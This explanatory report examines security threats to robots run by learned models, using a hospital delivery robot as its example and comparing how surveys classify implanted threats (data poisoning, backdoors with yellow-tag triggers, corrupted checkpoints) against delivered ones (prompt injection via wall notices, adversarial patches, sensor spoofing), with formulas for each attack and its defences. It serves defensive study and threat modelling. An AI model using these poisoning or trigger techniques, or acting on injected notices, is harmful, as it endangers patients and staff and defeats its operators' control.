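# Endogenous and exogenous threats to embodied AI

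## How learned models control robots and how attackers reach them

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world, as in a robot, drone or self-driving car. Engineers used to build such machines from specialised parts, with one program to recognise objects and another, largely hand-written, to plan a path. Many newer robots run on large learned models that turn camera images and ordinary sentences into movements. These robots are more flexible but also open to new kinds of attack. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker may no longer need to break into a motor controller, because changing information that the model relies on can be enough.

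A threat to a robot controlled by a learned model is endogenous, or implanted, if the fault is already in the robot's training data, weights (the numbers a model learns) or learned model of the world when it starts a task. The threat is exogenous, or delivered, if the fault arrives while the robot is working, through sensors, instructions, surroundings, networks, people or third-party tools. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, a survey by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), uses the terms this way, though researchers disagree over what counts as endogenous. In both cases, any harm comes from the movement of wheels or an arm, so this section first explains how a learned model produces movement.

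### A delivery robot and its control loop

The example throughout is a hypothetical hospital robot with a wheeled base, cameras, a storage drawer and one arm with a gripper. A nurse tells it to pick up a blood sample from a counter and take it to the laboratory.

Moxi, a robot made by the Texas company Diligent Robotics, distributes supplies and collects specimens in hospitals. *HoLLiE C* (2023), a paper about a different care robot, describes Moxi as a mobile platform with a humanoid upper body, a seven-jointed arm and a two-finger gripper. It has worked in more than 25 American hospitals, according to The Robot Report's *Five years of operation shape Diligent Robotics rollout of Moxi 2.0* (2026), and has made over 40,000 deliveries at Children's Hospital Los Angeles alone. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (2026) cites an early field study in which one hospital unit welcomed a delivery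 robot and another resented it, depending on workload and interruptions. Patients, visitors and contractors also pass such robots, though most have no authority to give the robots orders.

Liu, Guo and colleagues describe the robot's work as a loop. The software combines the instruction, the robot's memory and the latest camera images into a state, a description of the present situation. For example, the tube stands at the edge of the counter, the gripper is empty, and the nurse is half a metre to the left. The software uses the state to make a plan (approach, grasp, stow, drive) and the plan to choose an action, perhaps moving the arm three centimetres. The action changes the scene and often the camera's position, so the next image is different, and the loop runs again.

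A compact form leaves out the middle steps, which some robots never make explicit:

action = policy(weights, observation, instruction, memory)

The policy π is the learned function that turns observations and instructions into actions, written aₜ = π(θ, oₜ, ℓ, mₜ), where aₜ is the action at time step t. The weights θ normally stay fixed while the robot works. The observation oₜ holds the camera images and the robot's readings of its own joints, ℓ is the instruction, and mₜ is whatever the robot has kept from earlier, such as past images or a map. For many robots mₜ is empty. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, found that only a minority of the main models keep any history, and most of those are navigation models.

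To change the robot's action, an attacker has to change one of the four things in the brackets or interfere between the policy and the motors.

### Three architectures

One way to build the robot is to have a language model plan the task and direct separate skills. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes Google's model of this kind as a "high-level brain". Developers declare the robot's abilities as tools, such as a navigation program or a model that moves the arm. The planner breaks the request into steps, calls a tool for each one and watches live video to judge when to start the next. It can also call Google Search. In the hospital, it might call "drive to counter", then "grasp tube", then "drive to laboratory". An engineer can read that list before anything moves. But the planner takes in a lot of text and imagery from outside, and it often misjudges progress.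 It put video frames into the correct one of five stages of completion 57.4% of the time.

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a single network that maps camera images, robot state and a verbal instruction directly to robot movements. Developers take a model trained on images and text from the web and train it further on recordings of robots. OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, divides each dimension of a movement into numbered bins and outputs a bin number much as a language model outputs a word. Newer models such as π₀ generate a smooth "chunk" of many future actions at once, partly for speed. According to figures Kadam and Parsa collected, OpenVLA runs at about six steps a second on a single graphics card, while π₀ takes 73 milliseconds to compute a chunk and can control a robot at up to 50 steps a second. A VLA need not produce a written plan, and if it outputs only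 joint or gripper movements, nobody can inspect a step such as "grasp tube".

The remaining design plans with a world model, a learned model that predicts how the surroundings will change if the robot takes a given action. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) gives a clear example, V-JEPA 2-AC, whose developers trained its predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The user supplies a picture of the goal, which for the hospital robot might show the tube lying in the drawer. The system converts the goal picture and the current camera image into lists of numbers that summarise their content. It then samples many candidate action sequences, predicts the summary that each would lead to, and scores each by its distance from the goal:

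score = ‖predicted outcome of the actions − goal‖₁

Lower scores are better, so the system samples again around the lowest-scoring candidates and repeats this several times. It then carries out only the first action of the best sequence and plans again from the new image. *RoboJEPA* (2026) keeps the same video encoder but trains the predictor on a large mixture of robot demonstrations. Part of the danger in these systems is that the predictor can be wrong. If it mispredicts what happens to a tube when the gripper closes, the search can select a harmful movement even when it works as designed.

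Real products combine these designs. The planner in Gemini Robotics ER 2 uses a VLA to control movement, and some VLAs now predict future images as well as actions. Kadam and Parsa expect the strongest systems to need an understanding of both language and physical change.

### From demonstrations to updates

Different people have worked on the hospital robot at each stage before it reaches the ward.

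Training begins with demonstrations, in which a human operator steers a robot through a task while software records the images and movements. Because recordings are expensive, laboratories pool them. Open X-Embodiment, a common training set for academic vision-language-action models (VLAs), combines more than a million recordings from 21 institutions and 22 types of robot body. SmolVLA, a small open model, learned from 22,900 episodes in 481 datasets contributed by community members. Developers also use web video, simulation and clips generated by other models. At this stage, an operator can record a bad demonstration, a contributor can upload one, and anyone who supplies video or runs a generative model can alter the clips, all without changing the robot model's weights directly. Large companies rely mostly on their own recordings, which excludes many outsiders but doesn't protect against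 a dishonest employee.

Pretraining turns this material into a checkpoint, a saved set of weights that others can download, adapt and deploy. When the maker of the hospital robot downloads one, any of its weights could have been changed by the publisher, by someone who reposted an altered copy, or by someone who broke into the hosting site. The maker receives billions of numbers and may get little documentation with them. NVIDIA describes the later versions of its widely used GR00T model only in release notes, and Kadam and Parsa complain that outsiders therefore cannot check the data and evaluations to the standard of a published paper.

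The maker then fine-tunes the checkpoint by training it further on the maker's own robot and tasks. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its on-device VLA can adapt to an entirely new robot body with a few hours of data. When the dataset is that small, one operator or data contractor may supply much of it. The engineers who run the training can change the data, the settings and the resulting weights.

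Once the robot is on the ward, its weights no longer change, but people around it can affect its inputs. The nurse can change the instruction, and a visitor can put an object or a sheet of paper in front of the camera. Someone on the network may be able to alter messages, depending on where the model runs. Among the research models that Kadam and Parsa compared, every one with named hardware ran on a desktop or data-centre processor or in the cloud, and navigation models usually ran on a remote server. Diligent, by contrast, told The Robot Report that all of Moxi's safety and autonomy behaviours run on board, so the robot can finish a task without Wi-Fi.

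Liu, Guo and colleagues sort attackers by this kind of access. A black-box attacker can only supply language, move objects or query the system and watch what it does. A grey-box attacker also knows something about the design or the robot's state, and a white-box attacker can access the weights or training data. A system-level attacker reaches network links, passwords or cloud services. Physical closeness matters separately, since a printed sheet has to be in the camera's view.

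Moxi 2.0 sends data from its work in hospitals to Diligent's cloud training system, which Amazon Web Services helped build, and receives improved versions of its world model as software updates. Diligent also used outside technology to develop the robot, including a component of NVIDIA's Cosmos models that processes laser scans. Anyone who controls a fleet's update channel can replace the weights on all its robots. A person with access only to a hospital corridor could also, in principle, influence future weights, because what a robot's camera records there may later become training data. This possibility follows from the system's design and is not a reported incident.

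### Names for the attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's standard vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. It classifies attacks partly by the stage of a model's life at which they happen and by what the attacker can reach.

Data poisoning means altering training data so that the model learns something an attacker wants. For example, an attacker might add recordings of a robot arm swinging close to a person's face, so that the model learns to treat this as normal.

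A backdoor is hidden behaviour, learned in training, that appears only under a chosen condition. The object, phrase or robot state that activates it is called the trigger. Without the trigger, the robot operates normally.

An adversarial patch is a printed or displayed pattern designed to make a model misread a scene or act wrongly. It may look to a nurse like a colourful sticker on a trolley.

Prompt injection is text from an unauthorised source that a model follows as if it were an instruction. For example, a robot may read a notice on a wall correctly but mistake it for an order.

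Sensor spoofing feeds a sensor a false signal, such as a fake laser echo in an empty corridor. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) groups it with jamming, which disrupts the sensor rather than deceiving it.

### Why a small error can grow

Suppose the policy moves the gripper two millimetres too far to the left. The next image comes from a position slightly off the path that the human demonstrators took, where the policy has less training data. Its next movement is therefore likely to be a little worse, and the error can keep growing. If the deviation grew by 10% at each step (an invented figure), two millimetres would become about 23 centimetres after fifty steps.

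When a policy learned from demonstrations runs by itself, its small errors can accumulate. Researchers have known about this compounding error problem since the earliest work on learning from demonstrations; *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) dates it to 1988. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) compares a policy's error on the demonstrators' data with its error when it runs by itself for H steps. For a family of control problems, the second error is larger by a factor that grows exponentially with H, for any smooth policy without complicated randomness. This holds even where the physical system damps disturbances on its own. The proof uses two systems that look the same in the demonstrations, where the corrections that steady one destabilise the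 other. In a simulation of such a case, purely random commands did worse than the learned policies at first but better in the end, because their errors did not accumulate.

The result concerns deliberately hard cases and mistakes that no attacker caused, so it does not mean that every robot's errors grow exponentially. Feedback lets a robot notice a missed grasp and try again. Simchowitz and colleagues found that executing actions in chunks, using policies that can represent several strategies, and collecting demonstrations over a wider range of situations can each limit the error.

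An attacker can cause a dangerous movement without producing all of it. A disturbed image changes the start of an action chunk, the action moves the camera, and the altered view feeds the next decision. Liu, Guo and colleagues describe this sequence for attacks on VLAs. Chunking seems to both help and hurt here. It limits the accumulation of ordinary errors, but a robot that carries out sixteen actions before using a new image will complete all sixteen even if they are bad.

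### What an attack success rate counts

Most experiments on these attacks report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which an attack produces the effect its study defines as success. The rate can vary greatly with that definition. Liu, Guo and colleagues separate a planning-level rate, which counts trials where the plan meets the attacker's goal, from an execution-level rate, which counts trials where the final state of the world meets it. In an invented test of 100 trials, the hospital robot reads a notice with an instruction to deliver the sample to the wrong floor. The planner adopts the new destination in 80 trials, but a locked lift or blocked route stops the delivery in 60 of those. The planning-level rate is 80% and the execution-level rate is 20%.

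Studies also differ over whether the attacker must cause a particular outcome or only make the robot fail its task. Causing failure can be easy because some models fail without any attacker. Kadam and Parsa cite the LIBERO-PRO test, in which OpenVLA and π₀, which both had success rates above 90% on a standard set of simulated tasks, fell to 0% after the testers moved objects slightly from their training positions. Failures caused by such small changes can be wrongly attributed to an attack unless the study also reports how often the robot succeeds in the same scene without the attack.

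An attack with a lower reported success rate may well be the more serious one, because studies differ in the attacker's access, the test setting and what counts as success. One study might report 90% in a simulator, where the attacker had the model's weights and any failed task counted as a successful attack. Another might report 40% on a real arm, where the attacker had to use a printed sheet to make the gripper pick up one specific object.

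## What "endogenous" and "exogenous" mean

Researchers define "endogenous" and "exogenous" differently. Suppose a hospital asks the maker of its delivery robot for protection against exogenous threats. Some published definitions would include a contractor who supplies bad training data, but another would not, because the data would have shaped the model before the robot reached the ward.

In ordinary English, endogenous means arising from within and exogenous means coming from outside. A fault in a robot that runs on a learned model can be both. For example, a stranger can upload a bad recording to a public dataset, and the recording can then affect the robot's weights through training.

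### How three surveys use the words

*Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) classifies weaknesses as endogenous or exogenous. Endogenous weaknesses originate within the system and include worn parts, failing sensors, software bugs and bad designs. One of the paper's examples is mechanical trouble in da Vinci surgical robots, which has sometimes forced surgeons to switch to open surgery. Exogenous weaknesses come from changing surroundings or hostile people, and include tampering with hardware, deceptive images and break-ins over a network.

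The scheme becomes harder to follow when Xing and colleagues turn to attacks. Every attack has an attacker, so they classify attacks by the kind of weakness exploited. Attacks on firmware, the low-level software that controls hardware, are therefore endogenous. So are supply-chain attacks, in which someone inserts malicious code during development or deployment. But they classify data poisoning as exogenous, even though it also involves tampering, in this case with training data, before the robot is finished. They list sensor failure in both categories and cite the same source on vehicle accidents each time.

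Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, apply "endogenous" to the inherent flaws of language-model agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan, remember and operate tools. These flaws, such as poor reasoning, forgetting, or values that conflict with those of users, can do harm without any attacker. For example, a shopping agent may choose the products that advertisers promote over the ones that suit the customer. Exogenous threats are attacks by outsiders, including prompt injection, deceptive inputs, poisoning, backdoors and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its safety restrictions. A further class, interaction threats, covers feedback between an agent and its surroundings, its tools or other agents.

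Under this scheme, a backdoor is exogenous even when it is in the model's weights. Xu and colleagues write that attackers "internally implant long-term, latent malicious behaviors", so they seem to classify threats by whether an attacker is involved. The classes also overlap. Xu and colleagues cite the same experiment under endogenous perception failures, exogenous attacks, and interaction threats. In that experiment, researchers put deceptive pop-up windows on the screens of agents that operate computers. The attack succeeded 86% of the time on average and cut the agents' task success by 47%.

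In their survey of robots with world models, Liu, Chen and colleagues define endogenous threats as those implanted in the robot and exogenous threats as those delivered from outside, for example through third-party tools. An implanted threat may be in the data, the weights, the representations (the model's internal summaries of what it perceives) or the learned dynamics (its predictions of how things will change). Poisoning and backdoors therefore both count as endogenous, even when an outsider is responsible. They cite the survey by Xing and colleagues, which classifies poisoning as exogenous, among the earlier surveys that theirs is meant to complement, but do not mention this difference.

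The table applies the three schemes to six cases. A blank means the survey does not classify the case. The last column is reconstructed from the one-sentence definition, because Liu, Chen and colleagues sort attacks by stage in their own tables.

| Case | Xing and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Liu, Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Exogenous | Exogenous; contaminated knowledge sources also appear as endogenous | Endogenous |
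| Backdoor in a learned model | | Exogenous; also interaction if something in the surroundings triggers it | Endogenous |
| Jailbreak | Exogenous | Exogenous | Exogenous |
| Broken sensor | Both | | |
| Compromised supplier | Endogenous | | Endogenous for data or weights; exogenous for outside tools |
| Misaligned values | | Endogenous | |

Only the jailbreak falls into the same class in all three columns. Some blanks mark threats that a paper discusses only in a related form. Xing and colleagues mention a hardware backdoor in a vehicle's sensors as an example of a supply-chain attack, but their list of attack types has no entry for a backdoor in a learned model. Xu and colleagues have no entry for suppliers, but they discuss malicious adapters (small sets of extra weights added to a model) under exogenous threats and malicious tool descriptions under interaction, so a dishonest supplier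 could fall into either class.

The usage of Liu, Chen and colleagues has not become standard. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) discuss poisoned data and backdoors as exogenous threats in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, a paper about robots in power grids, transport and other critical infrastructure. They treat sensor limitations, worn hardware and software defects as endogenous weaknesses, much as Xing and colleagues do.

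### Cause, time and location

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether an outsider caused the fault, when it entered the system, and where it is when harm occurs.

Suppose the hospital robot drops a blood sample. A contractor may have slipped bad demonstrations into its training data, or honest staff may have recorded every demonstration with dry tubes, so the policy never learned to grip a wet one. These faults have different causes, but both entered during training and are in the weights. If the robot let go because it mistook a visitor's notice for an order, an outsider is again to blame, but the fault entered during operation and is in the scene in front of the camera. If sunlight dazzled the camera, the fault also entered during operation, but nobody caused it.

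Engineers who study computer reliability separated such questions decades ago. In the 1990s, Jean-Claude Laprie published early versions of a scheme for classifying faults. According to *A Survey of Linguistic Structures for Application-level Fault-Tolerance* (2015), he described each fault from five viewpoints, including its cause, the phase in which it arose, whether it lies inside or outside the system's boundary, and how long it persists. Many combinations make no sense, and Laprie arrived at 17 classes. He later worked with Avižienis and colleagues on what is now the standard reference, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, which brought security into the same framework and identified 31 combinations. It groups these into development faults, hardware faults and faults that come from interaction with the outside. The groups overlap, so a manufacturing defect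 in a chip is both a development fault and a hardware fault.

Laprie also distinguished dormant faults from active ones. A dormant fault is inside the system but produces no error until the system's own operation or its environment activates it. This describes a backdoor well. The fault is internal and the trigger is usually external, so there is no need to choose either as the backdoor's true origin.

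Machine learning research has tended to address one question at a time. Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) focus on cause in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, separating failures that an attacker brings about from unintentional ones, in which a system produces "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". They tested the scheme with teams across Microsoft and 23 outside partners, and Microsoft then changed its software development process company-wide. Cause matters in practice because attackers adapt. If the hospital blocks one false notice, a determined visitor can write another, but fitting a better gripper does not make wet tubes harder to hold.

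*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) addresses the other two questions. Chu objects that existing schemes sort attacks by type without identifying the vulnerable component or the timescale of the threat, and proposes a grid that plots seven layers of an agent's software and organisation against timescales. When Chu placed the published research on this grid, only 6.3% of 144 entries fell in the layers for coordination between agents, the wider ecosystem and governance at the longer timescales, where Chu found the most severe threats. A simple division into endogenous and exogenous threats would have hidden this gap in the research.

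Location is the least stable of the three, because faults spread. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, divides a robot into layers for physical interaction, system software, algorithms and decisions, and cloud services and data, then traces how trouble in one layer reaches another. A false laser reading can lead to a wrong map, then a bad route, and finally a collision. Some failures may have no single location at all. Li and colleagues cite an earlier review which argues that robots fail because of mismatches across the whole system, not only because of flaws in the language model or the machinery. For instance, a planner designed for an arm that stops instantly and an arm controller that relies on the planner to allow for a delay would each pass their own tests, but could fail when used together.

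The three surveys use different criteria to separate endogenous from exogenous threats. Xu and colleagues classify threats mainly by cause. Liu, Chen and colleagues classify them mainly by location, and their word "implanted" also suggests an early time of entry. Xing and colleagues switch between criteria. Their malicious supplier and their data poisoner are both outsiders who act before the robot starts work and leave a fault inside it, so they can't be classifying one as endogenous and the other as exogenous by cause, location or time of entry.

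### Mixed and interaction classes

Some authors add another class for cases with both internal and external causes. Xing and colleagues call it "inter-dimensional". Their examples include attackers exploiting software bugs, heat or humidity wearing out hardware, misunderstood instructions, ransomware, and long, secret campaigns by well-resourced attackers. Sharma and Pursiainen call cases in which outside pressure exploits or accelerates an internal weakness "mixed vulnerabilities".

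Almost any successful attack would fit the inter-dimensional class, so the class does little to sort attacks. Xing and colleagues treat false GPS signals as an exogenous attack, but also explain that weak authentication makes receivers easier to fool. They list zero-day exploits, which use undisclosed software flaws, as endogenous, yet their own example of an inter-dimensional threat is an attacker exploiting a software bug.

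Naming both causes is still useful when investigators describe a particular failure. Liu, Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker can choose a surface, load or lighting condition that the robot's simulator modelled badly, without altering the model. For example, an attacker might polish a hospital corridor because the robot's world model overestimates the grip of its wheels. The model's error would predate the attack, but the robot would skid only because the attacker had made the floor slippery. Either better training or a rougher floor would prevent the skid.

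Xu and colleagues base their interaction class on a different idea, feedback. They describe exogenous attacks as "inherently unidirectional", meaning that influence runs only from the attacker to the agent. But their exogenous class includes jailbreaks that take many messages, including one in which the attacker adjusts the conversation as it goes. Feedback distinguishes the classes even less well for robots. A robot's movements change what its camera sees next, so a printed sticker and a fault in the weights both act through a feedback loop.

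The class does capture failures that the other two miss when several agents work together. Xu and colleagues describe studies in which language models debated a problem and some gave up correct answers after seeing others' wrong ones. The models could solve the task, and no attacker was present. Similarly, two hospital robots that both give way at a lift could block the corridor while each waits for the other, even though each works properly when engineers test it alone. It would be misleading to say the fault lies inside either robot or came from outside.

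In addition to these classes, Xu and colleagues identify six underlying mechanisms and recommend finding the mechanism before deciding on the origin. One mechanism is a model's failure to keep instructions separate from other text, which makes both prompt injection and jailbreaks possible. Liu, Guo and colleagues likewise record an attack's technique separately from its entry point.

### A working definition

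The rest of this report uses both words as Liu, Chen and colleagues do, but adds a cut-off that they do not specify, the start of the robot's task. A threat is endogenous if it is already present in data, weights, representations or learned dynamics when the task starts, and exogenous if it reaches the robot afterwards.

The cut-off is convenient because a robot's weights normally stay fixed while it works. It also separates material that a developer could, in principle, examine beforehand from material that does not exist yet, such as a notice someone later puts on a wall. The definition depends on time and location, not cause, so a threat can be endogenous whether or not anyone meant harm.

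That makes the word "implanted" slightly misleading, since many endogenous faults arise without anyone planting them. The policy that never learned to grip a wet tube has such a fault, and so does a world model that was trained honestly but predicts collisions badly. Liu, Chen and colleagues note that world models can hallucinate objects or underestimate the risk of a collision without any malicious input, and that attackers can search for situations that trigger these errors. An attacker can therefore exploit an accidental training error years later.

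It also blurs the line between a backdoor and an adversarial patch, either of which could involve a sticker on a hospital trolley. A backdoor works because someone trained the model to respond to the sticker, whereas a patch is designed to exploit a model that nobody has tampered with. But the model's weights also determine its response to the patch, and they did so before the patch existed. If every such susceptibility counted as an endogenous threat, almost no threats would be exogenous.

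A reasonable test is what the attacker must supply. If the model has already learned a specific wrong response and an ordinary object can trigger it, the threat is endogenous. If the attacker must supply the misleading content, such as a specially computed pattern or a false order, it is exogenous. Some cases will still be hard to place. Suppose every demonstration ended with a yellow tag in view, and the robot learned to release whatever it was holding when it saw one. Nobody planned this, but anyone who noticed it could use it exactly like a backdoor. Under the working definition, the fault is endogenous, even though the attacker did nothing before the robot reached the ward.

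Broken hardware does not fit well into either class. A cracked camera lens is in the robot before the task begins, so it does not arrive from outside during operation, but it is also not in the data, the weights or anything else the model has learned. The same is true of firmware that someone altered at the factory. Xing and colleagues' usage handles these cases better, and calling them hardware faults and firmware attacks is clearer than forcing them into either class.

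Suppliers can also create either kind of threat. A company that sells the hospital a corrupted checkpoint creates an endogenous threat, while one that runs a dishonest online map service creates an exogenous threat each time the robot consults the map. A software update can start as an exogenous threat, since it reaches the robot over a network, but once the robot installs it, any fault in the new weights is endogenous to the next task.

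Memory raises the same difficulty without any change to the weights. If the robot reads a false notice during Monday's delivery and saves the text, the threat is exogenous to that delivery. When the robot sets out on Tuesday, the text is already in its stored data, so the same threat is now endogenous, although nobody has touched the robot in between.

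## The case for organising defences by origin

A company that makes hospital robots on a limited security budget could divide its security work by origin, with one programme for endogenous (implanted) threats and another for exogenous (delivered) threats. The case for doing so is that the two kinds of threat need different access, act at different times, last for different periods, call for different countermeasures and fall to different people to prevent. This argument is reconstructed from surveys, a standards body's taxonomy and European law rather than taken from a single author.

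### Access, timing, duration and responsibility

An attacker needs a printer and a visitor's pass to put a misleading notice on a ward wall. Changing the robot's weights requires access to a dataset, a training script or a checkpoint, but not to the hospital. Vassilev and colleagues list these as separate capabilities. An attacker who controls training data, model parameters or source code can carry out poisoning, while control over a finished model's inputs allows evasion, their term for altering an input so that the model gets it wrong.

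Recorded incidents suggest that attackers can reach a system's inputs much more easily than its training. ID.me, a face recognition service that several US state agencies used to check identities, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool it in the second half of 2020, some with masks, deepfakes or images of other people. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. They describe only three documented cases. The comparison is rough, since ID.me counted individual attempts and a successful poisoning may go unnoticed.

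Backdoors need both kinds of access, because the attacker must first influence training and later get the trigger in front of the camera. The second step may be easy. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin et al., 2026), a survey of attacks on VLAs and defences against them, describes a backdoor triggered by common physical objects, so someone only has to put the right object in view.

Timing affects how thorough a defence can be. The maker may have weeks to examine a checkpoint's weights between downloading it and shipping robots. But a defence against a delivered threat has to keep up with the control loop, which allows 20 milliseconds per step in a robot that acts 50 times a second. Li, Yin and colleagues warn that a safety measure that adds delay can make a correct decision come too late. Some tests for tampered weights are only practical in advance. For example, one method that Vassilev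 and colleagues describe uses a second model to recognise backdoored ones, which requires first training thousands of example models.

The two kinds of threat also differ in how long they last. An adversarial patch influences the policy for as long as it stays in view. If the robot keeps no memory, the influence ends soon after someone takes the patch down. Altered weights survive restarts and changes of ward until someone replaces them, and further training may not repair them. According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers have designed "latent" backdoors that persist when a developer fine-tunes the last few layers of a model on clean data. In federated learning, however, where many devices train a shared model by sending in updates, most backdoors fade if the compromised devices stop taking part regularly.

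Finally, different people can prevent each kind of threat. Hospital staff can remove a notice and decide who may give the robot orders, which the maker is not there to do, but they need the maker to inspect the robot's billions of weights. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that handing operational decisions to autonomous systems blurs responsibility among designers, operators, infrastructure owners and the system itself. Dividing threats by origin would at least give each party a list of threats to prevent.

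This last step is the weakest. The hospital has some control over whether the robot encounters a hostile notice, but the maker largely determines how easily such a notice can mislead it. They therefore share responsibility for delivered threats, while the maker and its suppliers are almost entirely responsible for implanted ones.

### What each attacker changes

The difference in countermeasures is easier to see in the policy formula, action = π(weights θ, observation o, instruction ℓ, memory m).

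A delivered attack leaves θ as it is. The attacker has some set Δ of possible changes to the input, such as every pattern that fits on a ten-centimetre sticker, and searches it for the most harmful one:

find the δ in Δ that maximises harm(π(θ, o + δ, ℓ, m))

Here δ is the change to the observation, and "harm" measures whatever the attacker wants to increase, such as the distance between the gripper and the tube it should pick up. The attacker can search for a harmful instruction in the same way.

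An implanted attack changes θ, often through the training data. Most VLAs learn by behaviour cloning, which means imitating recorded demonstrations. Li, Yin and colleagues give the usual training objective, which in simplified form is:

loss(θ) = − average over demonstrations of Σₜ log π(aₜ | observations up to t, ℓ)

In this formula, π is the probability that the policy assigns to the action the demonstrator took at step t. The loss falls as those actions become more probable, so training adjusts the weights to imitate the demonstrator. The loss is calculated the same way whether the demonstration is good or bad.

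Suppose an attacker supplies a small share ε of the demonstrations, and each of them pairs a yellow tag with a harmful movement. The loss then has two parts:

loss(θ) = (1 − ε) × loss on honest demonstrations + ε × loss on poisoned demonstrations

A large network can reduce both parts at once, because the tag appears in one group of demonstrations and not in the other. If the attack works, training produces altered weights θ′ that meet two conditions:

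π(θ′, o, ℓ, m) ≈ π(θ, o, ℓ, m) for ordinary observations

π(θ′, o + trigger, ℓ, m) ≈ the harmful action

The split is a simplified reconstruction, but it helps explain a finding by Li, Yin and colleagues that a few poisoned trajectories can create a backdoor without spoiling performance on clean tasks. An ordinary acceptance test can miss the fault because even a thousand deliveries with no yellow tag in sight would test only the first condition. Cruder poisoning, which makes a model worse at everything, is easier to catch because it lowers the model's scores on standard tests. An attacker who can edit the checkpoint directly may aim for the same two conditions without supplying any demonstrations.

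### Matching the defence to the change

Robust training counters a delivered attack by carrying out the attacker's search in advance. In adversarial training, developers look for the most damaging change to each training example and teach the model to give the correct answer anyway:

choose θ to minimise the average of (the largest loss that any δ in Δ can cause)

Randomised smoothing runs a classifier on many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. For some inputs, this makes it possible to prove that no change below a certain size will alter that answer. Formal verification analyses the network itself to obtain a similar proof, but it scales poorly to large networks.

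Vassilev and colleagues identify these three classes of defence as the ones that have resisted evasion. Many others have failed. One pair of researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs, and another team defeated 13 published defences. However, these three classes reduce accuracy somewhat and need extra computation. A guarantee about classifying a single image also does not cover a robot's whole movement, and Li, Yin and colleagues list certified robustness for complete trajectories as an open problem.

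Input checks can catch altered input before it reaches the model and influences an action. The hospital robot might compare its camera images with its laser scans, or accept a new destination only from a nurse who has signed in.

These defences do little against a backdoor. A yellow tag is an ordinary object, so an input check is unlikely to reject it. Adversarial training requires the correct action for each example, but a poisoned demonstration labels the attacker's action as correct. Adversarial training on such data could therefore make the harmful response more reliable.

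A defender looking for an implanted fault has to examine the robot's history and its weights. Provenance records help the maker to confirm that a checkpoint is the one its publisher released, and to exclude recordings from unknown contributors. Data sanitisation removes training examples that differ from the rest. Some weight-inspection methods search for a small pattern that reliably changes the model's answers, since such a pattern may be a trigger. If the maker finds a fault, it can prune the affected parts of the network, fine-tune the model on clean data or retrain it. These measures do not stop an adversarial patch, which can fool a model that has no implanted fault.

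These defences also have serious limits against implanted faults. A provenance record will not expose a publisher who poisoned the data before signing the checkpoint. Vassilev and colleagues note that most backdoor defences are designed for convolutional networks, an older type of image classifier, and for triggers with a fixed pattern. They also cite a result that backdoors cannot be distinguished from natural features of the data without further assumptions about the attack. Knowing a fault's origin can direct a defender to the weights, but experiments are needed to show whether the fault can be found there.

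The two sets of techniques also overlap, because the same mathematics can defend against both kinds of threat, although engineers have to apply it in different places. BagFlip, a defence against poisoning, extends randomised smoothing by adding noise to both training and test examples.

### A sticker and a checkpoint in a fleet of 5,000

An example with invented figures shows how much a threat's origin can matter to a manufacturer. A company has 5,000 hospital robots that all run the same checkpoint. An attacker puts an adversarial patch in a corridor that four of the robots each pass through 25 times a day. If the patch makes a robot swerve on 30% of passes, it causes 30 incidents a day. Because these all happen in the same place, staff soon find the patch and peel it off, which stops the incidents.

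Suppose the attacker instead poisons the checkpoint so that a robot swerves when it sees a common type of yellow waste bin. The company sends the checkpoint to all 5,000 robots as a routine update. If each robot passes ten such bins a day and the backdoor works 30% of the time, the robots will swerve 15,000 times a day across many hospitals. Moving one bin makes almost no difference. The company has to withdraw the checkpoint, choose an earlier version and check whether that version was trained on the same poisoned data.

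A careful attacker would choose a rarer trigger. If the backdoor responded only to an unusual sticker, the fleet would operate normally until somebody displayed one. One sticker in the same corridor would affect the same four robots as the patch and could cause the same 30 incidents a day. But removing the sticker would leave the backdoor in all 5,000 robots.

But the patch also exploits a weakness in the shared weights, so the other 4,996 robots would probably react to a copy of it in much the same way. Some patches also work across different models. Removing one copy ends that attack but leaves the fleet just as susceptible to others like it.

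The two cases differ in the effort needed to reach many robots. An attacker has to place a new patch in every corridor, but needs only one successful intrusion to plant the poisoned checkpoint, which the company's own update system then distributes. An exogenous attack can have the same reach if it comes through a shared service. If all 5,000 robots consulted one online map, a false entry could affect the whole fleet within minutes. The patch attack is small in scale because it requires placing a physical object, which many exogenous threats do not.

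### Similar divisions in research, standards and law

Security practitioners rarely use the words "endogenous" and "exogenous", but similar distinctions are well established. Li, Yin and colleagues organise their survey by whether an attack happens at training time or at inference time, when the finished model is in use. Poisoning and backdoors fall under training time, and adversarial patches and jailbreaks under inference time. They sort defences by the same two stages to link each threat to the stage at which engineers can reduce it.

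It makes sense to sort attacks and defences separately, because a defence may be applied at a different stage from the attack it counters. Adversarial training, for example, takes place before deployment but protects against adversarial patches that appear afterwards. Engineers can therefore use an attack's origin to work out what a defence must handle, but not always when to build it.

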